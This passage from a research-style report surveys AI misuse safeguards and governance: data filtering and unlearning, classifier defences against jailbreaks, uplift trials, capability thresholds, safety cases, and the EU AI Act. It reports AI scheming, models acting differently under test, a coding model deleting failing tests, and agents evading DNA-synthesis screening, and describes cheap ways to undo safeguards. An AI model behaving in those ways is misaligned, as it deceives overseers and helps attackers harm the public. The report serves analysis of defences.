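The model therefore lost a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology. It had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so this is weak evidence about a leading model. The team also found that adding the classifier that scored best on artificial examples made the filter worse on real documents, which suggests that hazardous text is hard to define.

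Commercial practice may be some way behind this research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### What legitimate science loses

Filters also remove harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Some of the loss comes from removing whole documents, since a useful paper may contain one unwanted passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering smaller pieces of text instead.

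The usual tests could easily miss the damage, because they cover biology at school or college level and a virologist needs to know far more. A study of protein language models gives a better idea of the damage. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

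In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the fall came from one family of viruses, and results for some other families barely changed, so the protection was uneven. The filter protects the public only to the extent that it makes the model worse for people who study viruses, including vaccine researchers, who need to know how viruses mutate.

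### Putting the knowledge back

"Unlearning" costs less than filtering because developers start with a finished model and train it further to stop using the unwanted knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous topics. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking initially worked about as well as filtering.

Unlearning tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and further training can usually bring it back within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking wore off even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. A business could therefore undo the safeguard by accident when it trains a model further on its own documents, as businesses often do.

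Filtered models lasted much longer, resisting up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. Restoring their own largest protein model cost between $47 and $79. *Deep Ignorance* expects good training text to be harder to get than computing. Its harmless stand-in dataset and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

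Newer methods make removal harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and also trained the model to predict it poorly. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to a $100 reversal, it would cost about $2,000, which would still not deter a serious attacker.

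Filtering also fails when a model gets the information from another source. The filtered models answered hazardous-biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, because they lacked the facts but could still understand the text. A model with a search tool might find such passages itself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied text this way, but a combination of attacks defeated every defence. O'Brien, the study's lead author, has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution and expects it to become less effective as models improve.

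This failure may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it. The model then adds only its help in explaining and applying the passage. A developer that runs its own model can even use the weakness by giving trusted researchers a database of the missing material.

### Modules that developers can delete

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it. To serve a vaccine laboratory as well as the public, a developer would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM for getting both models from one training run.

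Each layer of the model gets a small group of extra artificial neurons for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the learning goes mainly into the virology module. Afterwards the developer can delete that module or keep it for approved users. With four subjects, each present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

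In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as filtering the training text did, and the removal was about as resistant to retraining. Retraining almost completely restored the knowledge removed by an unlearning method tested alongside it. GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half the training text had no subject label. A filter misses unlabelled hazardous text, but GRAM still placed much of what the model learned from it in the right module.

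Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the performance gap between models with and without a module widened with size, but larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject than smaller ones. The team measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether they can help in a laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any product and may never do so, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

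GRAM changes the problem from separating knowledge to deciding which users should have access to it, which depends on the same kind of vetting as access to hacking models.

### Guards on questions and answers

Most safeguards in current AI products screen requests and answers. Anthropic (2025), which also promotes its models to biologists, describes the safeguards it added with Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain tasks. These safeguards rely on classifiers, which are filters like those that block hacking requests.

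Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the computing power needed and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The next version, tested on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, refused 0.05% and added about 1% to the computing power needed.

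Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity while it writes, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done the calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares this design with three earlier ones. A serious breach here is an attack that answered more than five target questions at least half as well as an unguarded model would:

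| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | about 28 |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | about 4 |

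The later design clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it protects better. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches on average, and even at that rate there is roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none by luck.

Hours of effort are more informative than the breach rate per attempt, because attackers keep trying and can reuse any method that works. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest design and found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. That is a probability of about 0.000005, which would be better than SIL 4 on the IEC 61508 scale, but the comparison would be badly misleading because it ignores this persistence and reuse. Experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked on many questions against the previous, two-stage design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

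The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic, so virologists, like security professionals, could be refused far more often. The researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking each answer's risk category, such as advanced virology, against the user's verified credentials.

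### Answers with less detail

A model can also give part of an answer. If asked about a virus, it might explain how the disease spreads and how vaccines work but leave out laboratory procedures. This gives a student what they need and a specialist at least some information.

It is hard to check that the dangerous part of an answer is gone. Refusals are easy to count, but a partial answer has to be read by a person or program that can recognize any remaining hazardous content. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested six combinations of models and safeguards on biology questions. Two distinguished risky from harmless requests well enough, but this was due to the underlying Claude Opus model, and the added safeguards made no independent contribution. On 104 new pairs of requests, the system still distinguished risky from harmless requests but interfered with more than the permitted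 20% of the harmless ones. None of the automated checkers that scored several criteria together passed the tests Mahato set for them. The study gives no evidence that limiting detail removes the hazardous content or lowers the risk, though the idea is sensible.

### A hierarchy of controls

People often call all these measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) discusses whether that idea is over-simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The white paper it announces, *AI Guardrails*, favors a hierarchy of controls and several layers of protection.

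Machine builders put safe design before guards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies this order to AI, ranking measures that change the training data or the model above measures that change the surrounding system. Filtering the training data would then rank above placing classifiers around the model.

The evidence supports this order only in part. A customer who buys a machine without a sharp edge has no reason to grind a new one, but an attacker with a filtered model wants to restore the missing knowledge and may be able to do so for less than $100. Anthropic's classifiers are lower in the hierarchy, yet they resisted attacks for most of 1,700 hours. The attacker with the filtered model could alter the model itself, while those facing the classifiers could only send it requests. Which control is stronger therefore depends on whether the developer keeps the model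 on its own computers.

York's advice about layers has better support. Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to several attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the judgments of the probe and an external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, so the probe was the better addition to a classifier. Nuclear weapon designers apply the same principle by choosing safety devices that work in different ways.

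Some layers lie outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes technical safeguards in AI systems from societal ones such as physical controls and supply chain security. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert in a test of evading such screening. Layers are not independent if the same model can help an attacker get past two of them.

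### Comparing people with and without AI

A filter's failure rate measures how often hazardous answers get through, not how much difference they make. One answer that solves a problem someone is stuck on could matter far more than a hundred that repeat a library book. Researchers try to measure this difference with uplift trials, in which they give one group an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same tasks, and compare the results.

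The two main recent trials had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

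The other trial took place in a laboratory, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, among the 153 participants, those with AI did not complete significantly more tasks than those without it, though they did modestly better on intermediate steps.

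These findings are compatible, because knowing what to do is easier to get from a screen than the skill to do it. The laboratory result is still limited comfort. Suppose 150 novices split evenly into two groups, and 4 of the 75 without AI finish the work. About 13 of the 75 with AI would have to finish before the usual statistical test detected a difference, so a trial of this size could miss a doubling. Modest gains on single steps can also add up. If a project has five steps and the chance of completing each one rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing them all rises two and a half times:

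0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and today's are much better. Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because people with some university biology can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers, so they may gain more. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on everything the models could do. Models that need less skilful questioning could provide more uplift even if they had no more biological knowledge.

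Earlier trials were weaker still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions a classroom exercise with no control group and a small trial of GPT-4 that found no significant effect. It proposes setting criteria before a trial starts, including how reliably different users must succeed with a model's instructions. No ethical trial can have volunteers make a weapon, so researchers must infer the risk from harmless tasks.

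Even so, uplift is a better measure of risk here than a failure rate. It resembles the estimate of unprotected risk in IEC 61508. Researchers can also run the same comparison on a vaccine project to measure how much of a model's beneficial use a safeguard preserves.

### After the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filtering the training data matters most for open releases because it changes the model itself, although attackers can reverse the change. Open models also benefit research because universities can study them in detail and scientists can adapt them without asking a company's permission. Many of the biological models that researchers rely on are open.

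Developers who release weights therefore have to do their safety work beforehand. They can retrain the model as an attacker might, using text that stands in for hazardous material, and measure uplift with the retrained version. They would learn very little from testing whether the original model refuses requests.

The choice of comparison then becomes contentious. A developer can argue that a new open model adds little if people can already download one nearly as good. That may be true of each release and still mislead, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each one raised an attacker's chance of success by only a tenth over the last, seven releases would almost double it:

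1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

A developer could see that growth by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone. But the developer still would not know from this comparison whether withholding the seventh model would help once the first six were public.

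## Safety cases and capability thresholds for frontier AI

To decide how much danger is acceptable before releasing a model, the leading AI companies start from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Engineers following IEC 61508 would instead start from a tolerable frequency, such as one explosion in 20,000 years. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. It may do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting.

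### What a threshold triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation ones, with exemptions only for trusted users, as well as bug bounties and protection against model theft. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.

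The policy's most precise threshold concerns AI that does AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by:

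9 × 9 = 81

In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. As a result, the stricter standard is now only a recommendation. It calls for a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known types of chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it.

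OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a High model and during development of a Critical one.

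The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case before general release.

All three companies judge their own models. Anthropic determines whether its models have reached a threshold, and a governance body inside Google decides whether a safety case is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group advises management, which makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outside reviewers comment on Anthropic's risk reports but do not decide on releases.

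The companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas IEC 61508 will have had three editions in almost thirty years. Frequent revision is reasonable for technology that changes this fast, but it makes a threshold less dependable as a limit. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same day, the company said it was rewriting the framework that defines that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold still worked as a warning, since OpenAI added stronger monitoring and confirmed the rating two weeks later.

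### The numbers a threshold leaves out

A SIL describes how reliable a protection must be. A capability threshold describes how dangerous the product could be without protection, which is an earlier step in the same calculation. The pressure vessel from the discussion of IEC 61508 makes the difference clear:

| Quantity | Pressure vessel | Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons |
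|---|---|---|
| Harm | Explosion | Weapons use with catastrophic damage |
| Expected frequency without protection | 0.1 a year | Not given; the model could "significantly help" |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.00005 a year | Not given; users not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| Largest allowed failure probability | 0.0005 per demand, in SIL 3 | Not given; classifiers at least as robust as the first generation |
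| Evidence about the protection | Failure data, analysis, rules for design | Attacks by testers, bug bounties, tracking of real threats |

To fill in the right-hand column, someone would have to estimate how many people make a serious attempt and how often the model's help would lead to success. Suppose 50 people a year try, and with the model's full help each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without safeguards, that makes 0.5 catastrophes a year. If society tolerated one in 10,000 years, the largest allowed failure probability would be:

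0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The safeguards could then fail against at most 2 in 10,000 of these people, which is in SIL 3. The limit has to be per person rather than per request, because one person can send thousands of requests. But if only 5 people tried, each with a 0.1% chance, the limit would be 2 in 100, which is in SIL 1. Nobody has good data for choosing between these cases.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify a level of assurance. Two teams could both promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, yet one could accept a thousand times more risk than the other.

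Some researchers have tried to set a numerical limit on risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance with company policy by the think tank IAPS, used a maximum yearly risk between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion, measured before safeguards. It found that an early version of Anthropic's thresholds probably exceeded even the top of this range. Because the range spans a factor of a million, it also leaves the hardest part of the decision open.

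Sandia's engineers could divide Walske's limit of one in a billion among a weapon's subsystems, even though no data could confirm it. "Sufficiently minimize" provides no number to divide among a classifier, an identity check and a monitoring team, although defenders of the current thresholds can reasonably say that a made-up frequency would give false confidence.

### Cannot, could not get away with it, would not

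Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases suit systems that no detailed standard covers, because the developer has to explain why the particular system is safe rather than follow a fixed list of rules. Many engineers draw this argument as a diagram linking a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation.

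Safety cases for frontier models mostly combine three arguments. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out versions of them in 2024. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. A safeguards argument is that filters, vetting and monitoring would prevent the harm. These measures can also guard against the model itself, for example when a trusted program checks the work of a model that might be hostile. A trust argument is that the model would not cause the harm even if it could.

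Trust arguments are most useful for harm that a model might start on its own. They are less useful against misuse, because an honest and helpful model may still help a customer who lies about having permission. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes gathering evidence through fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. However, a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction would only just reach SIL 1, even if the test results held in real use.

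*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes this as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all three arguments. On misalignment, it argues first from inability, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then from trust, claiming that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The last argument concerns safeguards, but Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that these would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic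 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

### An inability argument with an expiry date

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant and argues that it could not enable a novice to break into a hospital's network:

1. Such an attack would take an expert about 40 hours of connected work.
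2. The assistant can finish tasks that take an expert up to 5 hours, and nearly always fails at longer ones.
3. Testers gave it good tools and many attempts, removed its training to refuse, and found no sign that it was holding back.
4. A novice could not join the assistant's shorter pieces of work into a complete attack.

This is a respectable argument. The second step is easy to test, and the company does not have to guess how many criminals will try or how clever their requests will be. The fourth step is the weakest because another company could sell software that joins the pieces together.

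Even if all four steps are true today, the argument will not last. The assistant's limit has to double three times to go from 5 hours to 40. If the limit doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber abilities in late 2025, the argument would fail after two years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate, the argument would fail after about 14 months.

The missing ability is also one that legitimate customers want. A company that buys a coding assistant wants it to work for a week without losing track of the task, and the developer's engineers are trying to make that possible. Boiler makers also rely on inability when they fit a pump that cannot raise the pressure high enough to burst the vessel, but nobody's business depends on replacing that pump with a stronger one every few months.

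Developers can no longer argue that the leading models are safe because they lack dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and trust. The inability argument can last longer where few customers want the missing skill, which is part of the appeal of leaving some knowledge of viruses out of a general model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

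The evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

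Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is the more worrying finding, because a reassuring result means little if a dangerous model could easily get the same one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models were seriously misaligned, and an assessment cleared 95% of the sound models but also 60% of the misaligned ones:

Sound models cleared: 900 × 0.95 = 855

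Misaligned models cleared: 100 × 0.60 = 60

Share of cleared models that are misaligned: 60 ÷ 915 ≈ 6.6%

Passing the assessment would lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 6.6%.

The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

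An earlier review had also relied heavily on the model's inability. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

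By November that margin looked thinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on automated R&D, where it is getting harder to argue that models lack the dangerous capability.

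Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case on misalignment to rely heavily on capability limits. Anthropic expects to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' inclinations as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This order makes sense only if the later arguments are ready when the argument from capability limits fails. METR's October review is evidence that they were not ready, at least in the form Anthropic presented them. A company in that position could keep its more capable models out of high-stakes work until the arguments were ready, but those are the models its customers and researchers would most want to use.

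### What safety engineers object to

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, worry in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that AI companies draw the system boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories for predicting a model's behavior. Aircraft engineers can test a wing at some loads and calculate its strength at others because they understand how metal bends. A model's safe answers to a thousand test questions give much less reason to expect a safe answer to a new kind of question. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that using everyday methods more does not make them rigorous enough.

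Feakins and colleagues argue that developers make their safety case too late. They say work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model and on showing that testers found nothing alarming. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly have to justify its choice of training data, its training methods and its plans for monitoring the model until it is retired.

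Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a known source of trouble in AI, becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests, and it learns to delete the tests it fails. The resulting bugs might be a nuisance in a video game but could kill someone in software that calculates drug doses. A developer may sensibly reserve its strongest safeguards for catastrophes, but it should record the flaw before the model is put to a use where the flaw could cause one.

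If a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, and an engineer treated that harm as infinite, no finite safeguard would make the risk tolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids treating the harm as infinite, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate. In their scheme, the risk's "owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For a frontier model, the owner is normally the developer, and most of the people at risk have no say.

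AI developers can fairly reply that they have to learn much of what they know about a model by testing it once it is finished. An aircraft designer knows roughly how a thicker spar will affect a wing, but nobody can yet predict the effect of a training change on a model's behavior that well. Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. This difficulty explains why current safety cases are weak, but they are still too weak for critical uses.

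Others doubt that safety cases should be the priority. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that asking a company to defend a conclusion encourages poor reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish evidence that other scientists can examine. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both reject a polished argument written at the end of development. Cotra's proposal is more urgent while so much of the evidence remains private.

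In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York try to widen the boundary of the safety case by making the argument about the AI model one part of an argument about the whole system and the people around it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness, and is open about the trade-offs. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace how they support each other. A grounded case follows established safety practice, with attention to context and effort in proportion to risk.

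Like an operational design domain, this approach suits a hospital that uses a model for a fixed job. A model's maker does not know most of its customers' settings, but it could publish the conditions its safety argument depends on, and each customer could then show that it meets them. A hospital has good reason to cooperate, but a customer who wants the model for an attack would ignore the conditions or lie about meeting them, so the maker would still need its own defences against misuse.

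## The EU AI Act and intended purpose

Companies set their own capability thresholds, but anyone who sells AI in the EU must also obey the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act grew out of European product safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy states what the product is for, assesses the risks of that use and declares that the product complies. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so military lawyers still review weapons.

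### How a hiring tool gets its risk class

The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and its instructions and advertisements both count as evidence of the purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from that purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Both definitions are close to those in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

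According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Act treats certain uses of AI in employment, education and law enforcement as high-risk. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check its training data, keep records and let people oversee the ranking. It would also have to plan for a recruiter who rejects everyone below tenth place without reading their applications. If the company sold nearly the same code for ranking songs, none of these duties would apply, because the purpose would be different.

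This approach can address some harms from a system that works as intended. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the company must check for discrimination even if the employer is satisfied with the ranking.

AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience is exempt unless its failure would be dangerous. This exemption resembles the Fraunhofer team's rule for comfort functions in fuzes. A component that hurts people only when it works correctly would meet neither condition.

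### A model with no purpose to classify

A large language model can rank job applicants, plan a holiday or write an exploit. Its maker could state the purpose as "general assistance", but nobody could assign a risk class from that description. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

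The Act distinguishes the model from the systems that companies build with it. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants gives it a high-risk purpose, and can take on the provider's duties as a result. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and allow testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. As with Khlaaf's operational design domains, the assessment becomes manageable once someone has specified the use.

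Other duties apply to the model regardless of its use. Providers must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread widely. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

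Legislators needed a trigger for these extra duties that did not depend on purpose, and they chose computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

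6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just below the threshold, and training on 20 trillion tokens would put the model above it. The model does not suddenly become more dangerous between those two points, so the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can contest the classification.

### What the code of practice asks

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

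Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing risk and applies it to each model. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk, decides in advance which are acceptable, and leaves a margin for error. It also sends a report on the model and its safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. After a serious incident, it has between two and fifteen days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

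Much of this resembles the companies' own thresholds, and the code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The advantage is that a regulator sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

### What is enforceable in December 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

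| Rules | Apply from | Largest fine for most companies |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
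| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For most companies the limit is whichever figure is higher. The last two dates were originally in August 2026 and August 2027. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the statements of reasons that accompany the law, legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance. A hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030. The amendment also leaves AI in machinery mainly to machinery law.

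The rules for models without an intended purpose have therefore become enforceable before the rules for narrow products, where the concept of intended purpose works best.

### Banning an app that works

The Act prohibits some products outright, including "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. Better engineering would only make the image more convincing. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment to the Act through Parliament, says the apps overwhelmingly affect women and exist to humiliate and degrade them.

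The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the ban followed outrage over images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. A ban on specialized apps alone would not have covered Grok, because it is a general chatbot.

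The law therefore bans the sale of a system in either of two situations. One is that making such material is its intended purpose. The other is that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The results differ by product:

| Product | May the provider offer it? |
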